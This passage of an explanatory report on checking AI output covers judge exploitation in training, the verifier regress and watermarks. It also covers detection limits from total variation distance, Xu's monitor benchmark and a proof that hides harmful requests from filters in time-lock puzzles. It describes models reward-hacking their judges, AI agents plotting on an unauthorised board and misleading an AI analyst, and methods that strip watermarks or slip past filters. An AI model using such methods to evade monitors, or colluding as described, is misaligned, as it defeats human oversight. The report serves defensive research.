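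Developers may at least be able to find a judge's weak spots before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, took 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept as correct. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. Models came to exploit their judge in 12 of 36 training runs, and in all 12 the first kind of answer they exploited was the one with the highest product. Ranking the answers by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that kind in only 6 of the 12.

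A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether models would exploit it. Models exploited the more accurate of two closely related judges in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the other in only one. They never exploited a judge that accepted almost none of the worthless answers. Auditing a judge before training is therefore worthwhile. However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the bad answers in a small model because they were otherwise too rare, and their method predicts only the first exploit, not the ones that replace it.

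A developer can also keep a checker out of training altogether. This gives the checker only limited protection, because using its results to choose between agents also optimises against it. A company that builds ten versions of an agent and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms is running best-of-10 selection against its own monitor. That is mild pressure compared with penalising an agent in training whenever a monitor flags its chain of thought.

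### Who checks the checker?

If an AI system needs checking, an AI system that checks it needs checking for the same reason. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes this regress in mathematics and software. A proof is only as trustworthy as its verifier, the verifier needs verifying in turn, and the chain usually ends with a person whose reasoning nobody can verify.

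Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to formalize the regress in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is safe. He argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a fully general AI would have to be just as general, so the theorem would also apply to that supervisor, to its own supervisor, and so on without end.

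The theorem excludes a guarantee that covers every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs and measure how often a monitor misses a known kind of sabotage. Yampolskiy accepts that each further check makes an error less likely, though never impossible. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of violations would together miss 0.1%. But AI monitors may not be independent, because they may share weights, training methods and data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of this problem in AI research agents.

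The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a more practical objection in *Godzilla Strategies*. He compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* is more optimistic and suggests that AI systems that would be unsafe alone might be safe under the right "checks and balances". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Wentworth says he is mostly objecting to plans that make one AI the primary protection against another. If a monitor can only shut an agent down, its failure leaves people no worse off than having no monitor, provided they haven't relaxed some other safeguard because of it.

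This regress occurred in practice in the summer of 2026, when METR investigated an attack by AI agents and relied heavily on other AI systems to analyse what had happened. According to Semafor, one AI analyst suggested that another had overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was actually an unauthorised message board where the agents had been plotting.

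A person could correct that mistake by knowing one fact. If every level of checking were this much easier than the one below, people could judge a short critique instead of the work itself, and the regress would matter much less. Dataconomy's *How AI can monitor itself* (2025) describes experiments designed to test this idea, which it compares to managers reviewing their subordinates' evaluations. The idea is plausible when a critique points to a line of code or a checkable fact, but less so when the critique faults the design of an experiment.

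Better models will be better at both evading monitors and building them, and EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats the outcome as a race between these two abilities. Developers who catch uncooperative behaviour early can correct it and keep using their models to build the next monitor, but developers who fall behind lose their models' help in catching up.

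## The case for evidence from outside the models

Optimists and sceptics about AI checkers mostly argue about how well one model can judge another from its output. A third group would use AI checkers for sorting but base verdicts on evidence the generator can't shape, such as a camera's digital signature, a company's records, or a rule that blocks an action regardless of the agent's reasons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) takes roughly this position on synthetic media. It relies on marks that companies deliberately add to their models' output, and makes detectors that look for unintended traces of AI optional because they were not "mature enough" to meet the legal standard.

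### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for recording where a file came from. A camera, an editing program or an image generator can attach a record called a manifest when it saves a file. The manifest contains statements about the file, for instance that an AI system made it or that someone cropped it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how digital signatures reveal tampering with the manifest.

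The software first computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel does. It then combines this hash with hashes of all the statements into a single claim, which it signs with a private key, as the explainer site imgkey describes. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has since altered the file or the statements. The signature belongs to the company that made the camera or software, according to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), which proposes a way for a named person to add their own. C2PA also provides for trusted time-stamps, which prove that a file existed at a given moment, so a video with a time-stamp from 2019 can't have come from a generator released in 2026.

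Checking a signature doesn't require guessing what real footage looks like. But a valid signature shows only that a particular company's product attached certain information about a file and that the file hasn't changed since. A camera can validly sign footage of a staged scene. The C2PA standard also doesn't specify which signers deserve trust, and C2PA keeps a separate list for that.

The record is easy to lose because it is attached to the picture rather than part of it. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and a platform may discard the record when it compresses an upload. C2PA addresses this by linking the record to a fingerprint or watermark that survives moderate changes, so that software can find the record again. Under the EU code, companies must try to preserve existing metadata on files that users feed into their AI systems, but platforms and search engines are only encouraged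 to preserve it.

A camera signature on Netanyahu's café video could have settled whether it was genuine. Its absence meant little, because few genuine videos have one. If, for example, 2% of genuine videos carry a camera signature and no fakes do, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. If 95% of genuine videos carried one, the factor would be 20. So a signature can show that a video is genuine today, but a missing one will be good evidence of forgery only when nearly all genuine videos have one.

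### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive copying that would destroy a manifest. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a well-known text watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens.

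Suppose the model is continuing the sentence "The morning was" and gives "cold" a probability of 50%, "chilly" 30% and "freezing" 20%. The key has put "chilly" and "freezing" on the green list. The software doubles the weight of the green words and rescales the total to 100%:

| Next word | List | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | red | 50% | 33% |
| chilly | green | 30% | 40% |
| freezing | green | 20% | 27% |

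The chance of a green word has risen from 50% to 67%, and every option still makes sense. The lists change after each token, so a reader doesn't notice the model favouring particular words.

Someone who has the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person writing without the key will land on green about half the time. For a text with $T$ tokens, $G$ of them green, the test statistic is

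$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would give. If 130 out of 200 tokens are green, $z$ is 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score as high. If 13 out of 20 are green, the proportion is the same but $z$ is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked texts would do at least as well.

Detecting a watermark takes only a key and some counting, and it doesn't get harder as models learn to write more like people. Watermarking deliberately restores a difference between human and AI text that only someone with the key can easily detect, so the sceptics' convergence argument doesn't apply.

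The mark depends on the model having a choice of words. After "the United States of", almost all the probability is on "America", and doubling the weight of every other word barely changes the outcome. Computer code and standard legal phrases therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay of the same length. Some critics argue that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). The code exempts text of up to 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

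Image watermarks use a similar idea. Software changes many pixels very slightly in a secret pattern, and a detector tests whether the picture matches that pattern more closely than it would by chance. Some systems use neural networks trained to add and detect the pattern, so the checker may still be an AI, but it looks for a mark its makers planted. Google's SynthID marks text, images, audio and video, according to the United Nations University.

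A determined opponent can remove a text watermark or forge one. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the green-list method on passages of about 300 tokens, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. The detector caught 99.3% of the watermarked passages at first, but only 9.7% after the researchers altered them to evade it. Human raters scored 89% of the altered passages they assessed highly for grammar or quality. The researchers also made the detector flag human writing as watermarked. A forged watermark could discredit an innocent writer, or a company whose model appeared to have written something vile. Digital signatures are harder to forge, because doing so requires the private key. These tests used a 2023 watermark and small models, so they don't show how well the watermarks now in commercial products would resist such attacks.

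A genuine watermark can mislead readers about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude may leave its watermark in text that it only proofread, formatted or translated. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), an article that quotes Claude may also carry the mark, and Anthropic doesn't present the mark as definitive proof that Claude wrote something. A school could therefore learn from a watermark that a pupil's essay had passed through Claude, but not who came up with the sentences, so the watermark may be of no use to a school that allows AI proofreading.

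### Searching a company's own records

*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposes a detection method that doesn't need a watermark. The company stores everything its model writes and, when someone submits a suspicious passage, searches the store for text with a similar meaning. With a database of 15 million outputs, the search found 80% to 97% of reworded passages at a false positive rate of 1%. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the method against a more persistent opponent and saw its accuracy fall from 100% to below 60%.

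Only the company that ran the model can make the search, and it has to keep private conversations to do it. The EU code makes such logging optional and does not accept it as sufficient alone. The code also requires signatories who keep logs to give users control over what is stored and for how long, so a user who wanted to hide a text could presumably have it deleted.

Another privacy rule in the code allows signatories to log only what the model wrote, not what the user gave it. This would limit what the log could prove in a dispute like Ostovitz's. If a pupil pasted in her own essay and asked for a spelling check, the log would contain an essay almost identical to hers, but not the original that showed she wrote it first.

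### Marking becomes a legal duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave companies until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market before that date. That extension has ended, so the duty now covers those systems too. Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Transparency rules also took effect in California in August, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

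The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The code generally requires images, audio and video to be marked with both a signed record and a watermark. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, of which 103 signed the part for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek or the image generator Midjourney.

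Anthropic watermarks Claude's output worldwide, not just in Europe. It has been adding the watermark to models released before August, but warns that text from six of them may not carry it reliably under some settings.

Open models leave a larger gap. The marking duty applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and Reed Smith notes that the Commission's guidelines make the same distinction for open-source software. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model has to mark what the chatbot writes, but someone who runs the same model at home may get text with no watermark, and no company has a log of it. The code encourages model developers to build watermarking into their models but doesn't require it.

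Access to the detection tools is uneven too. Signatories have to provide a free tool for detecting their marks, but they may restrict text detection to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and educational organisations, because its results are less reliable. Restricting access also makes it harder for forgers to practise on the tool, which is the trade-off Leibowicz and colleagues described for detectors. But a pupil who disputes the result of a school's check on an essay could be unable to use the tool.

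Each tool also detects only the marks it was built for. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a way to direct queries to the right tool. Until then, a teacher who doesn't know which model a pupil might have used may have to try every tool. If ten tools each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 10% of essays written without AI will trigger at least one of them.

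### Rules and proofs

Marks show where content came from, but a company monitoring its own agents usually knows that already. In that case, the outside evidence is a fixed rule or a mathematical proof. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes getting around Rice's theorem, the obstacle to any fully general safety check, by changing what the check has to decide.

In McCann's design, an agent's program can run any computation but can't affect the outside world directly. To send an email or change a database, it has to submit a request in a fixed format that states the action, the requester and the requester's level of trust. A separate gate checks the request against a list of permissions and carries it out or refuses it. The gate only has to read the current request, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do next. Every action passes through the gate, whereas a filter on outgoing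 email doesn't stop data from leaving through a web browser.

McCann, who works at the company Mashin, reports that 454 theorems about this approach have passed the proof checker Rocq. A proof checker uses fixed rules of logic to confirm that each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. It rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive the text is, so an untrusted model could write it. For properties that people can state exactly, even a crude mechanical check may be better than a model. In one experiment, a 20-line check beat nine language models.

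The hard part is stating the property to be proved. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts customer records, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that deletes every record meets that specification, because an empty list is in order. The company also needs to require that the output contain the same records as the input. That requirement is easy to add once somebody thinks of it, but nobody knows how to specify good safety research or an honest email as exactly.

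McCann also uses Rice's theorem against AI monitors, but the argument is weak there because a monitor like the one in Claude Code only has to assess one proposed command at a time. His better argument is that no finite set of rules captures what makes a text harmful or untrue. But his gate has the same problem. It can enforce a rule about whether an agent may email customers, but it can't tell whether the email deceives them. McCann acknowledges that such a system will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can act only through the gate, so it would fail in practice if a security flaw let the agent bypass it.

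### Human reviewers

People can judge properties that no rule captures, and some are good at recognising AI text. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article. Without special training, they did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had tried to disguise the AI text.

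That is strong evidence that AI text had not yet become indistinguishable from human writing. It is less helpful to a school, which can't have five experienced readers go through every essay. Readers who seldom used language models did far worse. The skill also doesn't carry over to every medium, since people have done much less well with recent AI video.

A reader who judges by style relies on the same kind of evidence as a detector, and a generator could learn to avoid the telltale phrases. People have a clearer advantage when they bring in facts from elsewhere, such as the other footage of Netanyahu's café or the editing history that Grady looks at. A teacher can also ask the pupil to explain a paragraph, which tests their understanding far better than any watermark.

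EU law relies on people in a different way. Publishers must visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but according to the European Commission, this duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer doesn't have to work out whether AI wrote the text, because the publisher already knows. Instead of a label, readers get someone to hold accountable for errors. That works for a newspaper with a reputation to lose, but not for an anonymous account, which has no editor to hold responsible.

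### What is left for AI checkers

Outside evidence can replace an AI checker where the people who run the generator cooperate, or where the property being checked is simple enough for a rule. For example, most AI-written essays might come from a few large companies that mark their output, and simple rules might be enough to block most forbidden commands. An AI checker would then be used only on the cases that the marks and rules had not settled.

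A detector's flags are less often correct when an earlier check has already removed most of the AI text. The school described earlier had 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On its own, the detector was right in about 91% of its flags. If the school first checks for watermarks and finds 80 of the AI essays without flagging any pupil's work, the detector has 920 essays left, 20 of them written by AI. It flags 18 of those and 9 written by pupils, so only two-thirds of its flags are correct, although its recall and false positive rate haven't changed.

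Even that is optimistic, because the remaining 20 essays are not a random sample. Many would come from pupils who used an unmarked model or reworked the text to remove the mark, and these essays may also be harder to detect. If the detector's recall on them is 50%, it flags 10 AI essays and 9 written by pupils. The school has still gained a lot, since it has caught 90 of the 100 AI essays, 80 of them without relying on the detector. But a flag from the detector alone is now correct only slightly more than half the time, so the school should look for other evidence before it accuses anyone.

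Something similar should happen with agents. If a gate blocks every plainly forbidden command, the monitor has to detect sabotage among the permitted ones, where harmful acts are rarer and look more like ordinary work. How much the monitor can add then depends on how much the remaining harmful acts differ from harmless ones.

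## How much difference is there to detect?

A checker can distinguish guilty items from innocent ones only to the extent that they differ in what it can see, and they may not differ at all. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference, and a short calculation turns it into an upper limit on the accuracy of any possible checker.

### From a distance to a ceiling

Take a detector that knows only whether an essay opens with a question. Suppose 50% of AI-written essays do, and 30% of pupils' essays. The TV is the largest gap between the two sources in how often anything happens. Here there are only two outcomes, a question or no question, and the gap is 20 percentage points for both, so the TV is 0.2. With more outcomes, the formula adds up the differences in probability and halves the total:

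$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Once a detector has a threshold, all it does is divide the possible essays into those it flags and those it doesn't. Recall minus the false positive rate is therefore the gap between the two sources in how often an essay lands in the flagged group. The TV is the largest such gap for any group of essays, so

$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} \le \text{TV}$$

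The left-hand side is Youden's J. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent items that a checker lets through, is half of J plus one half. Therefore

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

A detector reaches this ceiling by flagging exactly those essays that are more likely to come from AI than from a pupil. In the example, it would flag every essay that opens with a question. Its balanced accuracy would be 60%, the highest any detector could achieve from the opening alone.

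Sadasivan and colleagues derived a matching limit for AUROC. Besides being a probability, AUROC is the area under the curve that a detector traces when someone plots its recall against its false positive rate at every threshold. A detector that guesses follows the diagonal. A better one rises above the diagonal, but by no more than the TV, and recall can't exceed 100%. The area above the curve is therefore at least that of a triangle with two sides of length $1-\text{TV}$, which gives

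$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest balanced accuracy | Limit on AUROC | Highest recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to a school. At a TV of 0.5, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 will miss about half the AI essays if it may accuse only 1% of honest pupils. At a TV of 0.1 and under the same limit, the school with 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, could catch at most 11 of the AI essays and would falsely accuse 9 pupils. The detector in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, is possible only if the TV is at least 0.89.

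The AUROC limit is looser than the one on balanced accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues constructed a case in which a detector reaches the AUROC limit, but often no detector can. In the example of opening questions, the formula gives a limit of 0.68, while the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.6.

### What is the distance for real text?

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. Measuring it directly would mean estimating how often people and models produce each possible text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

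The inequality also means that any detector's results set a lower bound on the TV. OpenAI's withdrawn classifier flagged 26% of AI texts and 9% of human ones, so the TV on its test set was at least about 0.17. It could have been as high as 1 if the classifier missed most of the signal, so a poor detector is very weak evidence that there is little to detect. The five experienced readers misjudged only one article in 300, which sets a lower bound close to 1 for the kind of articles they read.

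The TV between AI and human text also depends on who wrote the human text. If a model's essays have a TV of only 0.1 from those of one group of pupils, a detector that catches 90% of the model's essays must falsely flag at least 80% of the group's essays. If that group makes up 5% of all pupils, the overall false positive rate could still be as low as 4%, and the school might never notice that the false accusations fall mostly on one group.

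### Many samples from one source

These limits apply to a checker that judges one item at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Sadasivan's team, argues that detection remains possible at any TV above 0 if the detector gets enough samples from the same source.

Suppose AI accounts open 55% of their posts with a question and human accounts 45%. The total variation distance (TV) for one post is 0.1, so a detector that sees one post can be right only 55% of the time. If it counts how many of an account's 100 posts open with a question and checks whether the total is above or below 50, it will be right about 84% of the time, and with 400 posts about 98%. Accuracy improves because the expected gap between the AI and human counts grows in proportion to the number of posts, while the random variation grows only with the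 square root of that number.

If the TV were 0.05 instead, the detector would need 400 posts, not 100, to be right 84% of the time. Halving the TV quadruples the number of samples, so the number needed grows roughly as $1/\text{TV}^2$. Chakraborty and colleagues give it as proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

where $A$ is the AUROC that the detector should reach. Some differences need fewer samples. If AI accounts used a phrase in one post out of ten that no person ever used, the TV would again be 0.1, but 44 posts would be enough to catch 99% of them without a single false alarm.

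In tests on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, detectors did better with longer texts, as the theory predicts. In one comparison, giving a detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. A second text should add less than that. If 0.73 had been the best possible score for one text, the TV could have been at most 0.46, and two independent texts could have raised the AUROC only to about 0.96. So the detector given one text probably missed some of the signal, or something else changed between the two tests. The texts came from GPT-2, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

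The result is useful to a platform that wants to know whether an account is a bot, because the platform can use hundreds of the account's posts to reach one verdict. A teacher has only one essay, and its sentences are not independent samples because they share a topic and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this kind of dependence raises the number of samples needed. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask a pupil to write several essays for one assignment.

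Even a teacher who kept a year of essays would have trouble, because a pupil may have used AI for only one of them. An account shared by a person and a model poses the same problem. If one post in ten comes from AI, the account differs from a human one by only a tenth as much as an all-AI account would, and the detector needs about a hundred times as many posts. It could also show only that some of the posts came from AI, not which ones.

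Extra samples can even strengthen a false accusation. Someone who naturally opens 55% of their posts with a question will look more like a bot with every post, because the detector compares them with the average person. An account's posts usually all come from one person, so they are not independent samples of human writing as a whole.

### How much of the signal do monitors use?

The limit on balanced accuracy applies to monitors as well as detectors. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how far language models fell short of this limit on a task built so that the total variation distance (TV) is known exactly.

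A company's AI assistant serves many customers, and a monitor has to catch it giving one customer another's data. If a customer asks for a delivery address, for example, and the assistant gives someone else's, nothing in the conversation reveals the leak as long as the address looks like any other. Whether the assistant leaked data depends on whether its answer would have changed in a second run where the other customer's data was different. Xu argues that sandbagging has the same structure, since it means doing worse in one situation than in another, but didn't test this.

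Xu prepared 40 types of personal data with four interchangeable values each. For each conversation, a program picked two of the values and tossed a coin to decide which one belonged to the customer. The value shown was then equally likely to be any of the four whether or not there was a leak, so the TV was 0. To raise the TV, Xu made some leaks conspicuous by taking the value from the wrong type of data. For example, the assistant might give a blood group as a delivery address. The TV equals the share of leaks that were conspicuous.

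At a TV of 0, all nine models performed at chance, the best possible result. At a TV of 1, where every leak was conspicuous, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that type of data scored 100%. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. More capable models didn't reliably do better, although with nine models Xu could have detected only a large effect. Some of the most capable gave nearly the same verdict every time.

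Xu then added an instruction for the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind. Among the seven models that took both tests, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference at a TV of 0, where it is mathematically impossible for it to make one.

The models may have detected the problem even without the rule. Under the original instructions, they only had to judge whether the conversation was safe to release, so a model might well have recognized that a blood group is not an address and treated the mismatch as a harmless glitch. The models also had to answer within 40 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, so the 60.9% may understate what a monitor that reasons first could do. The experiment does show that a monitor can fail to use most of an obvious signal when nobody has told it what the signal means.

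#### Imagining a second run

When the TV is 0, better instructions can't help, and the monitor needs more evidence. Xu compared three ways of getting it, each with and without a rule telling the monitor to block the conversation if the two values differed:

| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
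| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right-hand cell, the monitor had to predict the second run and compare it with the first. Its predicted value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the four at random. This was mostly because the models tended to repeat the value they had been shown. When Xu allowed the models to answer "can't tell", which was the only correct answer, they did so in 12.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the innocent conversations.

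An actual second run worked much better, but someone has to decide what to compare. A language model words its answers differently each time, so a rule that blocks a conversation over any difference also blocks innocent ones. In a test where a leak could also appear in a passing remark, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of the leaks in remarks. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of those leaks, but also flagged 75.7% of innocent conversations. At those rates, a company would either miss nearly every leak it hadn't anticipated or block most of its traffic.

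Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, using the second run to test whether the assistant changes its answer when the user states the opposite opinion. The models again scored at chance when they saw only one conversation. Adding a second run and a rule raised their average score to 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties on data leaks but 50% on sycophancy, so a monitor that passes a test for one kind of misconduct may be useless for another.

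#### Two judges and a flawed test

Xu's first version of the benchmark had a mistake that AI judges failed to catch. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand and asked two leading language models whether one conversation could reveal which value was the customer's own. Both approved all 40 pairs. A count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way. If neither value were more likely to be the larger, a split that uneven would occur about once in 37,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat chance by flagging large numbers, even if it had no ability to recognize leaks.

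Correcting the mistake overturned three of Xu's findings. For example, one model that had seemed impossible to improve reached 79%, and the average for models that had the customer's true value fell from 90% to 68.2%. The second judge's approval had added nothing, because both judges missed the same flaw in the same pairs.

Xu's task is artificial, though the pattern also held with conversations Xu produced by exploiting a real bug in software for running language models. The nine models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best available when the paper appeared in September 2026. Newer models might use far more of the signal at a TV of 1, but at a TV of 0 they would still score 50% from a single conversation.

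### A difference that costs too much to find

TV counts every difference between two distributions, including those that no computer could find in practice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who designed the green-list watermark, raised this point against the limit on text detectors. A computer chooses a model's words using pseudorandom numbers, all computed from a short starting number called the seed. With a 64-bit seed, a model can give at most about 18 billion billion different answers to a prompt. That is a tiny fraction of what people could write, so the TV between human and AI text is almost 1. In principle, a detector could generate all the answers and look for a match. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a practical detector gains nothing from this, because it can't tell good pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones.

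*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gap to prove a result about filters, which check a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because every message has to wait for them. The paper shows that for any filter, there can be a much slower model and a set of harmful requests that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones.

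The proof rests on an assumption from cryptography, that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can make quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve. The classic version, from 1996, works by repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 33, and do this five times. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can find the last number by a shortcut, while everyone else has to go through the steps in order. The general form is

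$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers and $t$ is the number of squarings. With small numbers anyone can find the primes, but when $n$ has hundreds of digits, cryptographers believe that nobody without them can skip ahead, even with many processors working in parallel. A quantum computer could break this version, though there are newer ones that might resist it.

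Ball and colleagues construct requests that carry a harmful instruction locked inside such a puzzle. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell these requests from ordinary ones, but the model has the time, so it unlocks the instruction and obeys. Anyone with enough time could separate the two kinds of request almost perfectly, so the TV is close to 1, but the fast filter does practically no better than it would if the TV were 0.

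The proof applies only if the filter is much faster than the model. If the model can take $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about $t^\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is some number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were ½, for instance, the theorem would guarantee that a model taking a million steps could defeat filters taking fewer than about a thousand. It doesn't cover filters that take half or a tenth as many steps as the model.

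#### What the proof says about ordinary use

The result doesn't show that every chatbot in use has a hole in its protections, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) could be read that way. The article says that the result should hold for any system based on filters, and for any future technology. But Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to look for puzzles and obey what it finds inside, and they accept that its behaviour may be "contrived". Marinov and Fitzgerald's *Lecture 18* (2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, points out that the theorem doesn't show that a particular, honestly trained model is already vulnerable.

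The theorem also doesn't give an error rate for ordinary traffic. Most people who want something harmful from a chatbot ask for it directly, and a small filter may catch nearly all of those requests. The theorem matters more when someone is determined to get past the filter, and when a company has to filter a model it didn't build and can't inspect. There is some practical support for this worry in a follow-up experiment that, according to Quanta Magazine, got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots, although the researchers said they hadn't used any cryptography. A somewhat stronger filter might have stopped those requests, whereas the theorem concerns requests that no equally fast filter could stop.

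A second theorem covers filters on answers, and it holds even for a filter more powerful than the model. But it assumes that an answer can do harm that would take the filter too long to work out. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client, where the harm may become clear only when someone carries out the plan. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that detects answers a reader would immediately recognize as dangerous.

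In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that a filter needs computing power comparable to the model's and access to its inner workings, and that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The proof supports a narrower claim, that a filter that uses very little computing power can't protect every possible model. It doesn't show that an equally powerful filter would work, and Marinov and Fitzgerald think such a filter could conceivably be fooled too.

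The point about inner workings seems sounder. In the proof, the model has to unlock the instruction before it can follow it, so the unlocked instruction exists somewhere in the model's computation. A checker that could read that computation wouldn't need to solve the puzzle itself.

### Three ways to lose accuracy

A checker that falls short of 100% may have had no signal, a signal it couldn't get at, or a signal it didn't use. Xu gives a formula that separates these losses. Let $\text{TV}_c$ be the largest gap between recall and false positive rate that any checker with a certain level of knowledge could achieve. A limit on computing time, like the one in Ball and colleagues' proof, fits in the same way. Then

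$$1 - \text{BA} = \frac{1-\text{TV}}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}-\text{TV}_c}{2} + \left(\frac{1+\text{TV}_c}{2} - \text{BA}\right)$$

where BA is the checker's balanced accuracy. The first term is the loss from having no signal, the second from a signal out of reach and the third from an unused one. Xu's experiments include a nearly pure case of each, shown here in percentage points:

| Test | No signal | Out of reach | Unused | Balanced accuracy |
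|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked values look ordinary | 50 | 0 | about 0 | about 50% |
| Leaks always show one particular ordinary value | 0 | 50 | about 0 | 49.8% |
| Leaked values are of the wrong kind | 0 | 0 | 39.1 | 60.9% |
| The same, with a rule naming what to check | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | 83.8% |

In the second row, a monitor given the value to look for would have scored 100%, but nothing in the conversation identified that value. A fast filter facing Ball and colleagues' hidden requests would lose about 50 points in the same column because it has too little time, rather than too little information.

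The first two rows have almost the same score but need different remedies. In the first, the monitor would need new evidence, such as a second run, because no instruction or larger model would help. In the second, someone could tell the monitor which value to look for. An unused signal is the easiest to recover, since a one-sentence rule or a 20-line program may be enough.

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) for real essays and real agents, so nobody can fill in such a table for them. A developer whose monitor does badly can still try simple remedies first. If a clearer instruction raises the score, the monitor had been missing signal it could use. If none of them helps, the developer can't easily tell whether there is more signal that this monitor can't detect or no more signal at all, and might spend a great deal on a larger monitor that has nothing more to find.

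## Do image, video and audio detectors keep up with new generators?

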